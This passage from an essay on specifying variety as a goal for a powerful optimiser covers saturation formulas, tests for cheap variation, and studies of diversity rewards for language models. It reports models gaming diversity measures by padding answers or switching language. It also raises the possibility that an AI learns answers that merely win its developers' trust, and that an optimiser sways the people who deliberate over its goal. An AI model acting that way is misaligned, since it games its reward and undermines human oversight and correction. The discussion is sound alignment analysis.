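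That is a reason to let joy saturate and not suffering, although critics who say that nobody benefits from variety will answer that the thousandth happy person has not felt the other 999 joys either. An author who wants some protection against fanaticism could use a lower limit that is very far away. Let the badness of x units of suffering be

B·x/(x + B),

which can never exceed B. If B is 1,000 times the most suffering that could ever exist within the comparison class, each further unit still counts for at least 99.8% of its full weight, so suffering never becomes cheap. The optimiser can also disregard sufficiently small risks, since a risk with probability p can never count for more than p·B. But B would be an enormous number, and the optimiser would still give up a great deal of joy to avoid a very small chance of catastrophe.

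## Testing a specification against cheap variation

An author can look for cheap variation, such as repainted walls, before any optimiser does. The test has three steps:

1. Write down the whole specification, including the features that define a type, every constant, the comparison class and the way variety combines with welfare.
2. Find the least costly outcome that satisfies it, or that comes within about 1% of the highest possible score.
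3. Describe that outcome in ordinary words, without the formula, and check whether the author would recognise it as varied.

The second step is the hard one because people who propose a goal tend to picture outcomes they already like. Schmidhuber pictured science and art when he proposed compression progress, and someone else thought of the encryption box. Instead of picturing outcomes, the author does better to list every known way to raise each term in the formula by one point, along with the resources each way uses, and assume that the optimiser will choose the way that uses the least. A second person with no attachment to the formula will probably find more ways to raise each term.

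For the third step, it helps to decide in advance what would count as varied, because an author who has just seen a world score 9.9 out of 10 may be too easily persuaded that it is varied.

### Why an optimiser finds such outcomes

Nearly any measure of variety works on familiar populations. People whose walls are different colours often differ in taste, income and friends as well, so counting wall colours in a hundred towns might rank the towns by variety in roughly the right order. Nobody in those towns chose a colour to raise the count, but an optimiser would, and it would change only the colour because people's tastes and friends are harder to change. The measure therefore matches the author's intention in the cases used to check it, but not in the cases the optimiser selects.

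Selection has this effect even when nobody tries to game the score. Suppose each candidate world's score is its real variety plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. On average, half of the top-scoring world's lead over a typical world is error. If errors can be much larger than real differences, as they can when labels take almost no effort to vary, almost all of the lead is error.

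Banning tricks one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Take the 100 patterns again, with A at 1.01 and the others at 1.00, and a rule that no two lives may be alike. Suppose repainting the walls lowers the value of a copy of A by 0.001, rearranging the furniture by 0.002, changing the person's name by 0.003 and changing their accent by 0.006. A hundred repainted copies score 100.9. If the author bans repainting, the optimiser rearranges furniture and scores 100.8. After further bans, it changes names for 100.7, then accents for 100.4. Each ban moves the optimum to whichever remaining trick lowers value least. The real mixture of patterns, at 100.01, wins only after the author has banned every trick that lowers the value of a life by less than about 0.01.

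### Five candidates and five tests

Some tricks are common enough to try on every specification:

- **Irrelevant label:** each copy of one life gets a different serial number or shade of paint.
- **Random noise:** each copy watches a different screen of random static.
- **Token sample:** nearly all resources go to copies of one life, and the rest pay for one specimen of every other kind.
- **Erased memory:** a mind forgets its best experience and has it again.
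- **Copied societies:** the optimiser designs one varied society and duplicates it.

In the table, the similarity-sensitive score is Leinster and Cobbold's diversity measure of order 2, multiplied by total welfare. Compression progress is summed over all minds, and every other candidate is calculated for the whole world at once.

| Candidate | Irrelevant label | Random noise | Token sample | Erased memory | Copied societies |
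|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct types | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Compression progress | Passes | Passes, except for encrypted text | Fails | Fails, unless forgetting loses credit | Fails |
| Similarity-sensitive score | Depends on the similarity values | Depends on the similarity values | Passes | Passes | Can fail |
| Concave value per type | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
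| Saturation View | Depends on the map | Depends on the map | Passes once regions fill up | Passes | Passes once regions fill up |

Compression progress fails the token-sample test because a learner needs only a few specimens of each kind to learn what they have in common. It also fails when societies are copied, because the sum counts the same discoveries again in every copy.

Noise is a harder test than a label for any measure based on distance. Two screens of a million random pixels differ in about half a million of them. If distance is the share of details that differ, and the screen makes up most of the description, two people watching static are about 0.5 apart, while the gardener and the composer in the earlier example were only 0.12 apart. The Saturation View's caps limit this effect, as they do for wall paint.

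The similarity-sensitive score can fail to penalise copying a society, because duplicating a whole population leaves every type's share unchanged. Adding new kinds of life instead would raise the score, but perhaps not by much. If any two human-like lives have a similarity of at least 0.01, the score can't exceed 100. A society of a million different lives, with every pair at exactly that minimum, scores 99.99. A thousand such societies with no life repeated would score 99.99999. Copying the first society a thousand times therefore scores only about 0.01% lower than creating a thousand different ones, so the optimiser will make copies if the first society's welfare is 0.02% higher than that of the alternatives.

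### A catalogue of specimens

The Saturation View has no outright failure in the table, but it still allows an outcome made mostly of copies. Forethought's formula applies the saturation function to the total welfare near each point on the map, so a thousand slightly different lives near a point add about as much value as a thousand copies of one of them. An optimiser therefore gains little from variety within each small neighbourhood. It finds the type of life that yields the most welfare per unit of resource, copies it until the neighbourhood is nearly saturated, then does the same in the next one.

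The earlier map, a line 10 units long with a cap and a reach of 1, shows how little variety this requires. Suppose the optimiser creates only the 11 types at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. The gaps between them are as bright as the types themselves. At position 3.3, for example, the type at 3 contributes 0.7 of its welfare and the type at 4 contributes 0.3. With 99 copies of each type and a welfare of 1 per life, the intensity is 99 along the whole line, so with φ(x) = x/(x + 1) the value is

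10 × 99/100 = 9.90,

which is 99% of the maximum. If the optimiser instead spread the same 1,089 lives evenly along the line, so that no two were of the same type, the value would be 9.905. The catalogue wins if its 11 types yield about 5% more welfare per unit of resource than the average type.

On the full map, with the tiny reach Forethought prefers, a complete catalogue might need 10²⁴ entries, which is far from a monoculture. Some authors would accept it.

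Others would object to the entries themselves. If the value-bearers are experiences, as they are by default in the draft, each entry is a moment. The version of "finishing a symphony" that takes the fewest resources to produce may be a mind that has just come into existence feeling that it has finished one. It needs no orchestra or years of practice, and it can stop existing as soon as the feeling fades. The catalogue could cover nearly every kind of joy without containing anyone who has a life. Counting whole lives would rule this out, but it would bring back the bias towards people with unusual lives. The entries also needn't be connected to one another. A singer can feel that she is performing a composer's song even if no composer wrote it.

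A shorter reach makes the catalogue longer. Halving it in the example increases the number of entries from 11 to 21, but if the author keeps shortening it, the optimiser can eventually gain from repainting walls. By choosing the reach, the author in effect decides how far apart two kinds of life can be before the gap between them needs filling. An author can set it by imagining the catalogue it would produce and asking which missing entries they would regret.

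### Whether the supply of types is unlimited

The critic who claims that barely good lives could all be different also argues more broadly that an optimiser could never run out of types. According to computational functionalism, a system's experiences depend only on the computation it runs. A designer can always build a more complicated computation, so there may be no limit to the number of distinct experiences. An optimiser could then keep adding lives that mix unique ecstasies with unique agonies until they outweighed any excellent world.

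Easily produced variation is a serious problem for specifications that use the number of distinct types or concave value per type. With concave value per type, each new type with a welfare of 1 adds another 0.5, however many types already exist.

The Saturation View is better protected. Forethought's draft addresses a similar worry about infinitely many barely good types, explaining that the view limits the total size of the region these types can cover, not their number. The finite caps limit the total across all types in the same way. For example, an endless series of new types might have caps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. Distinct experiences can also be close together, since a longer program may produce nearly the same experience as a shorter one.

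But if the caps add up to 1, at most 1,000 separate regions can have a cap of 0.001 or more. An author who believes there are endlessly many equally wonderful kinds of experience must either treat nearly all of them as nearly worthless or give up the ceiling on the total, along with its protection against fanaticism.

The critic's conclusion also depends on how the specification treats the agonies. If suffering saturates with the same limits as joy, and the agonies are as varied as the ecstasies, both can approach their limits and cancel out, leaving a score near zero. The mixed world does much better if the ecstasies are varied and the agonies are all alike. When the reach is tiny, the agonies affect only a small part of the map, while the ecstasies cover all of it. Such a world can score higher than an excellent one that covers the map slightly less fully. The critic is therefore right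 that a world full of agony could win, but it would win because repeated agonies barely lower the score, not because the supply of types is endless.

### Novelty search and quality-diversity

Computer scientists have been running small optimisers with variety requirements since at least 2008, when Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced *novelty search*. It breeds programs that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they get to the goal. In one of their mazes, programs that approached the goal got stuck in dead ends. Rewarding closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39.

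Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by where the simulated robot ended up. The maze's outer wall helped this measure work, because a robot that keeps reaching new places inside a closed maze must eventually reach the goal. When they opened the wall, robots could keep finding new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

*Quality-diversity* algorithms look for solutions that are both good and different from one another. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, a researcher chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm keeps the best solution it finds for each cell, so it produces a catalogue of specimens by design. A robot with a damaged leg, for example, can search a catalogue of thousands of gaits for one that still works. The engineer wants variety only as a means of finding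 a working gait, so one good specimen per cell is enough.

### Rewarding language models for diverse answers

More recent evidence comes from language models, which often repeat the same answer after developers train them to give good ones. When researchers asked one model four times for a single place to buy a leather wallet, it answered Amazon every time. Several groups have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a formula assigns each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward combines quality with diversity, much like W and D.

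*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a measure of diversity in wording with a measure of diversity in meaning. The first was the share of an answer's four-token sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same prompt (a token is a word or part of one). For the second, the researchers trained a classifier to judge whether two answers said essentially the same thing, and rewarded each answer according to how many of the others differed from it. They multiplied each diversity score by a quality score. They trained one model on 10,000 chat prompts and another on 10,000 maths problems, with eight answers to each.

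| Reward | Answers with different meanings | Maths: correct on one try | Maths: correct at least once in 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × unique word sequences | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The chat model averaged 5.28 different meanings before this training, so training for quality alone removed more than half of its variety. Rewarding unique word sequences recovered less than half of the loss, while rewarding differences in meaning recovered all of it. Adding the quality and meaning scores instead of multiplying them worked nearly as well, averaging 5.23 meanings, after the researchers put them on the same scale.

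In maths, the model often gamed the surface measure by writing in another language or commenting on the problem. In one example, it gave its final answer, then discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned and how it might have numbered the walls in the problem. No other answer contained those words, so the measure counted them as diversity.

This happened even though wrong answers received no reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also rewards diversity only when a solution is correct, because on hard problems diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness. Such a rule stops a model from giving up correctness for variety, but a model that already has the right answer can still add superficial variation to it.

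The measure of meaning was harder to game, but the result of 5.49 is less impressive than it looks. The benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human judgements as the classifier in the reward, so the two may share mistakes. The reward's classifier matched human judgements on only 78% of held-out pairs. Some of the new variety also looks superficial. The trained model recommended the brand Bellroy in two of four answers about wallets, with different reasons each time, although the user had asked for one suggestion without the reasoning. When asked four times to pick a number, it chose 53 twice, with different explanations. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, but a shopper who wanted a second option might consider them the same.

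### Distances between answers

Other groups measure meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The reward can then be the average distance between answers, but it has a known weakness: two clusters of duplicates can score higher than four different answers. Suppose four answers lie on a line from 0 to 1. If two are at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. If the answers are evenly spaced, it is only 0.56.

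Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) observed this in practice in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They trained models with different rewards to recommend a city to visit, then asked each one 100 times. The model trained only for quality kept recommending the same city. When average distance between answers was the diversity reward, two major cities dominated. The researchers' own diversity measure produced the widest range of cities. It is the determinant of a table of similarities between answers, which is zero if any two answers are identical. For just two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

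The reward uses the logarithm of the determinant, which falls without limit as the determinant approaches zero and makes training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each answer's similarity with itself. A group of n identical answers then scores ln(1 + n), while n answers with nothing in common score n × ln 2. Each copy adds less than the one before, with the second adding 58% as much as a new answer would and the tenth adding 14%. This is the same as applying the logarithm from the section on repetition to each type separately. The original measure gave any group with a repeat the worst possible score, so a change made for numerical stability also changed how the reward treats repetition.

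*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead rewards each answer for its distance from the nearest other answer. In the four-answer example, that distance is 0 for the clusters and 0.33 for the even spacing, so the two-city trick no longer works. The paper warns that rewarding diversity alone would encourage irrelevant, malformed, wordy or superficially different answers. It therefore withholds the diversity reward from low-quality answers and adds penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. These penalties would catch most of the tricks that Li and colleagues saw, but they too ban tricks one at a time.

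A larger embedding distance doesn't necessarily mean more of the variety people care about. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained a model on fiction, then tried two diversity rewards. One rewarded embedding distance. The other rewarded an even spread across nine genres, three tones and three styles, as judged by a language model, and different names in each story. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

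| Model | Average distance | Variety of tone | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.125 | 0.345 | 0.291 |
| After training on fiction | 0.174 | 0.532 | 0.546 |
| Then rewarded for distance | 0.230 | 0.360 | 0.237 |
| Then rewarded for categories and names | 0.226 | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Rewarding distance increased distance but removed nearly all of the gain in tone, and left less variety of style than the original model had. The model in the last row was trained on tone and style, so its high scores for them are unsurprising. However, it achieved almost the same distance as the model rewarded for distance, without any such reward.

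As a more independent check, three people rated the diversity of sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The model rewarded for categories and names averaged 3.87. A model trained with another method averaged only 2.95, although it had the largest average distance (0.236). Fewer than 2% of its stories were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that raters may give less credit for variety among bad stories. Chen and colleagues' determinant method, retrained on the story data, averaged 2.82, so its success with cities didn't carry over to stories.

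*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in conversations between several language models. The reward favoured responses that differed in meaning from recent messages, the start of the conversation and the other models' messages. Measured diversity of meaning rose substantially, but new vocabulary levelled off early. Within each conversation, the models reused words and patterns, which differed from one conversation to the next. This isn't clearly gaming, because people can say new things with old words, but the models may also have found a few phrases that the measure placed far apart.

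### The test applied to the story reward

The reward for categories and names is a good case for the three-step test because its formula is explicit. For names, the formula computes the share of the other stories in the group that use each of a story's names, averages those shares, subtracts the average from 1 and raises the result to the fifth power. If a story has three names and every other story uses all of them, it scores 0. If the model then adds a list of 27 invented names that no other story uses, the average share falls from 1 to 0.1, and the score rises to 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

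Solati Dehkordi and Lampos anticipated this, so they limit how many names count, based on how many the original model typically used. If the limit is five, the story with the long list scores (1 − 3/5)⁵ = 0.01. But the model can still score 1 by replacing the three shared names with new ones and leaving the rest of the story unchanged.

The formula does not include plot. The easiest way to earn full marks with ten stories may therefore be to tell one plot ten times with new names and different genres, tones and styles. That is better than ten identical stories, and a change of genre will often force some change in events. But the paper's opening example of the problem is a model whose stories differ in surface details while following the same course, so the ten retellings would probably not count as a solution.

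### How far the results carry over to a stronger optimiser

In the experiments, fairly small models with limited training exploited measures based on word sequences and average distance. A much stronger optimiser should be able to find the same exploits, so the results are also good evidence against using those measures with stronger optimisers.

The better results for meaning and for categories are less likely to carry over to a stronger optimiser, because a weak search may have missed the exploits. In Li and colleagues' chat experiment, the model wrote about 800,000 answers during training (10,000 prompts, eight answers to each, ten passes through the data). If the classifier mistook one repeated answer in a million for a new one, the model might never have come across such an answer. An optimiser that could examine a trillion repeated answers would find about a million that passed as new,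 and could then output only those.

Training of this kind also usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which keeps the output close to ordinary writing, where measures of variety are most reliable. Li and colleagues used a small penalty for chat and none for maths, and they describe the padding and language switching in the maths experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the penalty prevented some gaming. An optimiser that reshapes the world would have no comparable penalty to keep it close to familiar outcomes unless its author wrote one into the specification.

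The exploits were also easy to notice. Anyone who reads a maths solution can see that it continues after the answer, and a researcher can then change the reward and retrain the model. With a far stronger optimiser, the author may be unable to reverse the outcome or inspect more than a tiny part of it.

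## Leaving the judgement of what differs to people or trained models

Every defence so far against trivial differences, such as repainted walls, depends on someone supplying good numbers, such as similarities between types or caps on regions of a map. A short definition of a worthwhile difference would make those numbers unnecessary. If no such definition exists, the author has to rely on something that can make the judgement without one, such as a group of people, a model that has learned from people, or a future society that has had longer to think.

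### Whether a short definition exists

On LessWrong's account, three claims together support the *complexity-of-value thesis*, the view that an AI needs a large amount of information about values to act well on its own:

- What people value consists of many independent facts, and no simple rule generates them all.
- Attempts to reduce those facts to a short principle will fail.
- Value is fragile, so a small error in the description can lose most of it. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve none of the value instead of 95%.

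The philosopher William Frankena listed dozens of things that people value for their own sake, including "adventure and novelty", knowledge, beauty, friendship, self-expression and peace. An author who wants to specify only novelty still needs the other values, because they determine which differences matter. A slightly different shade of paint doesn't matter on a bedroom wall but can matter a great deal in an abstract painting. Changing one word in a long diary usually makes little difference, but it matters if that word is someone's answer to a marriage proposal.

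In a thought experiment on LessWrong, an author asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a convincing virtual world. Each time, the author has to explain something that didn't follow from earlier explanations. A request for worthwhile variety could go the same way, with the AI offering new serial numbers, then new wallpaper, then the same friendship between people with different names.

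A variety requirement doesn't need a full account of what people value. Someone can tell that sailing and gardening are different without knowing which is better, or how much of either a good world would contain. So the author can leave out many of the trade-offs between values, but probably not the values themselves.

The second claim rests partly on a counting argument. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes and only about 256⁹⁹⁰ strings of up to 990 bytes, so at most about one 1,000-byte string in 10²⁴ can have a description at least ten bytes shorter. But human values aren't random, because evolution and culture produced them. A fairly short program could in principle recover them by simulating evolution until a species like ours appeared. LessWrong sets this possibility aside because the simulation would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and might create and discard a hundred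 billion intelligent species. The counting argument is therefore a reason to doubt any particular short definition, but it can't show that none exists.

### A mind without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost everything humans value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most damage.

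Adding boredom to the list would not be enough. Another of Yudkowsky's imagined minds constantly feels that it is meeting something incredibly new, which would satisfy a requirement for felt novelty, but the feeling is false. A third makes genuine discoveries, which would satisfy a requirement for varied achievements, but nobody enjoys them because it isn't conscious. Neither mind would notice a mistake and correct it, because its goals would give it no reason to.

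Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replies in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that people could do much better than these examples suggest. Each example leaves out something enormous, which she compares to describing a face without mentioning nostrils. She thinks a hundred people who spent a hundred years writing down what could go wrong might get quite close to a good description. Machine learning might do better still, since a model trained on many faces represents them imperfectly but rarely omits the nostrils. She doesn't expect either method to capture human values exactly, but she doubts that every small error would destroy everything.

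Her comparison is persuasive for a system that produces typical examples, but an optimiser searches for extreme ones. A model that generates faces normally draws them from the range it has learned. When researchers search without restriction for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange fine patterns. Similarly, sampling from a language model produces varied essays, but searching for the essay with the highest average probability per word tends to produce one word repeated.

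Counting wall colours had the same weakness, since it tracked real variety in ordinary towns but not in the cases an optimiser selects. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the general argument, known as *extremal Goodhart*, that the outcome scoring highest on a slightly wrong measure would be about as good as a random one. He notes that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the wrong measure diverges from the right one. For variety, at least part of the explanation is that superficial differences usually take fewer resources to produce than deep ones.

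### How narrow the target is

In his replies to comments on the Saturation View, MacAskill agrees with Yudkowsky that value is fragile. He believes that a future with only joyful and varied human-like lives would miss most of the possible value, which would make the best futures a narrow target.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose 60 yes-or-no features of a life matter, each of the 2⁶⁰ combinations counts for an equal share of the map, and each life covers only its own combination. If the author forgets one feature, the optimiser can fix it at whichever setting takes fewer resources, and the outcome covers at most half the map. If the author forgets ten, it covers at most 1/1,024.

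The same model can also support Grace. If reach extends a little past combinations that differ in ten features, every combination lies within reach of one the optimiser has produced. With enough welfare, ten omissions would then lose very little. How fragile the view is therefore depends on the reach. MacAskill chose a tiny reach partly because he already thought that a near-best world would need enormous variety.

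Grace and MacAskill also use different standards. Grace asks whether people would recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, while MacAskill asks what share of the best possible value it achieves. A future with 0.1% of that value could still contain nothing but wonderful lives. The choice of standard matters when an author has to take risks. Someone who maximises expected value on MacAskill's scale would give up that future for a 1% chance of a perfect one and a 99% chance of one with no value.

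### Similarity as a value judgement

All these calculations depend on a correct map, which someone has to supply. If types and distances are value judgements, as Forethought's draft suggests, people could settle them through *reflective equilibrium*. This means comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases, and adjusting both until they fit together.

This answers the problem of trivial variation for a theorist, because if a world of repainted rooms gets a high score, the distances were wrong and the theorist can correct them. But an optimiser needs a distance for every pair of types it might produce, including pairs nobody has considered. A million types form about 500 billion pairs. Judging one pair a second without a break would take nearly 16,000 years, and MacAskill's ideal world would contain far more than a million types. People can therefore judge only a small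 sample and must use some rule to fill in the rest. The optimiser can search for mistakes in that rule, so most of the original problem remains for a specification.

Even the judgements in the sample may be inconsistent with each other. The draft's appendix requires distances to form a *metric*, which means among other things that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose people place an artist who both paints and sculpts 0.1 from a painter and 0.1 from a sculptor, but place the painter and the sculptor 0.9 apart. Each judgement seems reasonable, but a metric allows at most 0.2 between the painter and the sculptor. Reflection would have to change at least one of the three judgements, and the formula doesn't determine which.

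The Cosmos Institute essay objects to any fixed map. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them, so societies learn which lives are worth living by letting people try them. It also cites Karl Popper, who argued that if knowledge grows, people can't anticipate today what they will only know tomorrow. On this view, people work out what is worth wanting by living and arguing, and a map replaces that process with the intuitions of one philosopher and his collaborators.

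The possibility of new kinds of experience is a strong argument against making a map permanent. Someone who drew a map of musical experience in 1700 would have had no reason to include jazz. If jazz fell outside the map, the formula would give it no value and an optimiser would never produce it. Broad features such as feeling and complexity would help, but they might give jazz only a tiny region beside some older kind of dance music. The argument doesn't rule out a map that people keep revising as they learn.

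The essay also treats worthwhile variety as a by-product of people developing freely. MacAskill gives a reason to doubt this. He suggests that variety could be a moral public good, which everyone wants but no one has enough reason to provide alone. Suppose 100 people all have the same favourite life, worth 10 to each of them. Each could instead choose a distinctive life worth 9.9, and each person who does makes the world better by 0.01 in everyone's eyes. Nobody switches alone, because that means giving up 0.1 to gain 0.01. If all 100 switch, each gives up 0.1 and gains 1. People who are free but don't coordinate could therefore end up with a monoculture that none of them wanted.

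### Learning similarity from human judgements

One practical alternative to writing the map by hand is to train a model on people's judgements of likeness. The author shows people a life A and two others, B and C, and asks which of the two is more like A. A neural network assigns a distance d to each pair, and a common way to turn distances into a prediction is

probability that people choose B = 1/(1 + e^(d(A,B) − d(A,C))).

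If B is 1 away from A and C is 3 away, the network predicts an 88% chance that people will choose B. When people choose C instead, training moves C closer to A or B further away. After enough questions, the network can estimate distances between lives that nobody has compared.

The training data may not be enough to identify which features matter. Wall colour often correlates with taste and income, so a network could predict most answers correctly by giving weight to it. According to LessWrong, examples may leave 50 bytes of a 1,000-byte description ambiguous, which could be enough to ruin the result. Fifty bytes allow 2⁴⁰⁰ completions. The specification's author can add comparisons between lives that differ only in wall colour, but would then have to do the same for furniture, names and accents.

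In work on language models, the classifier that Li and colleagues trained on human judgements was a much better guide to variety than a count of unusual word sequences, but its labels differed from people's on about a fifth of new pairs. It was also labelling short answers that anyone can read, and people may disagree much more about strange forms of life. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that moral systems agree about everyday cases because people built them to fit those cases, and that they diverge sharply in extreme ones. Judgements of likeness could also diverge in extreme cases, which would leave the network with no agreed answer to learn.

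An optimiser exploits a learned measure by searching for lives that the network wrongly places far apart. The author can reduce this danger by limiting the search. Suppose the network misjudges one in a million ordinary human proposals in this way, and the system picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary proposals. Selecting the top 1% makes any kind of proposal at most 100 times as common, so the chance of picking a misjudged one is at most one in 10,000. A full search might pick one almost every time. Even with this limit, a system that made a million choices could pick about a hundred misjudged proposals, and it could never choose anything better than the best ordinary proposals.

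### A language model as judge

Another option is to ask a language model whether something is interestingly new. Its training data includes a great deal of writing about what bores and excites people, so the author doesn't need to collect thousands of comparisons first. OMNI, a system that Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used this idea to choose training tasks for an AI agent. It first estimated which tasks the agent was making progress on. It then prompted a language model with a description of what the agent could already do, to find out which of the remaining tasks were interesting.

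The second step deals with a weakness of learning progress, which can keep rewarding small variations on a task. An agent that can collect one piece of wood may still have something to learn from collecting two, then three, but most people would consider these nearly the same task. In OMNI's experiments, its agents learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by learning progress alone. A 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, had language models write new tasks and environments as code, then compared each with similar earlier ones to decide whether it was interestingly different.

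These experiments support using a language model to choose among tasks, but not relying on one as the only defence against a powerful optimiser. OMNI's agent had no incentive to fool the judge, because it earned its reward by completing tasks, not by convincing the judge that they were interesting. An optimiser rewarded for the judge's approval would have that incentive. Suppose Peer, the digital carver, wants approval for his next table leg. A sensible judge would reject "carve leg number 162,330" but might accept "carve a leg in memory of a lost friend, exploring grief through the grain of the wood", even if the two legs were identical.

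The judge therefore has to examine the outcome itself, not the optimiser's description of it. It can't inspect a whole galaxy, but it can inspect lives that someone else picks at random. If half of all lives are copies of A, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least two copies and expose the repetition. Random samples are much less useful when the judge's standards are wrong. For example, a judge that counts a life as a new kind because its room has been repainted will approve a whole sample of lives that differ only in that way.

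Using one model for every decision is also risky, because an exploit that works once will work every time. The author can consult several different models and retrain them whenever someone finds a mistake. Retraining is better than banning exploits one at a time, because a retrained model may also recognise related exploits. But models trained on similar text may share blind spots, especially about experiences that no human has had or described.

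Good answers in testing would not remove these doubts. One argument on LessWrong is that reasoning about facts has a simple core, so a system that learns to answer some factual questions well may also do well on very different ones. If values have no such core, success on a few moral questions is much weaker evidence of success on others. An advanced AI that seems to make correct moral judgements, with no clear explanation of how it learned to, may instead have learned which answers make its developers trust it.

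### Deferring the choice

The complexity-of-value thesis rules out simple goals specified directly, but it leaves room for what LessWrong calls "meta" solutions, in which the specification gives the AI a way to find out what to value. For example, the AI could ask people about ambiguous cases, or try to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea known as *coherent extrapolated volition*. LessWrong notes that nobody knows a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of their behaviour.

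A more modest version leaves the decision to actual people. The optimiser could use 1% of the available resources to build a first set of varied lives, then wait while people decide whether the differences are worth having. If they find only trivial differences, such as the colour of the walls, they can change the measure, and the mistake will have affected only that 1%. This would answer much of the Cosmos Institute's objection, because people could add new regions to the map as they discovered new ways to live.

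The second half of Grace's post supports this approach. She argues that if AI doesn't take over suddenly, the important question is whether people can correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. Laws, social pressure and campaigns already restrain many organisations whose aims differ from most people's. How well they would restrain AI is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on the speeds involved. If an optimiser doubles what it has built every year and a review takes three years, seven-eighths of what it has built by the end of the review will have appeared since the review began. The protection therefore depends on a limit that the optimiser can't exceed while people deliberate.

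People may also still disagree after deliberating. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a future in which the best experience repeats forever, and he asks whether they would change their minds on reflection. He calls the claim that most people would converge on similar values a strong, convenient and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. If the disagreement remains, a vote could let a majority fill the universe with copies of one experience. Dividing the resources would at least guarantee some variety, since those who want it could use their share to create it.

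An optimiser can exploit deliberation by influencing the people who deliberate. It could show them the arguments most likely to make wall colours seem important, or create a trillion digital people who already think so and ask them to vote. The author can prevent the added votes by fixing in advance who takes part. Selective arguments are harder to prevent, because people need information about possible lives to judge them, and the optimiser may be the only source.
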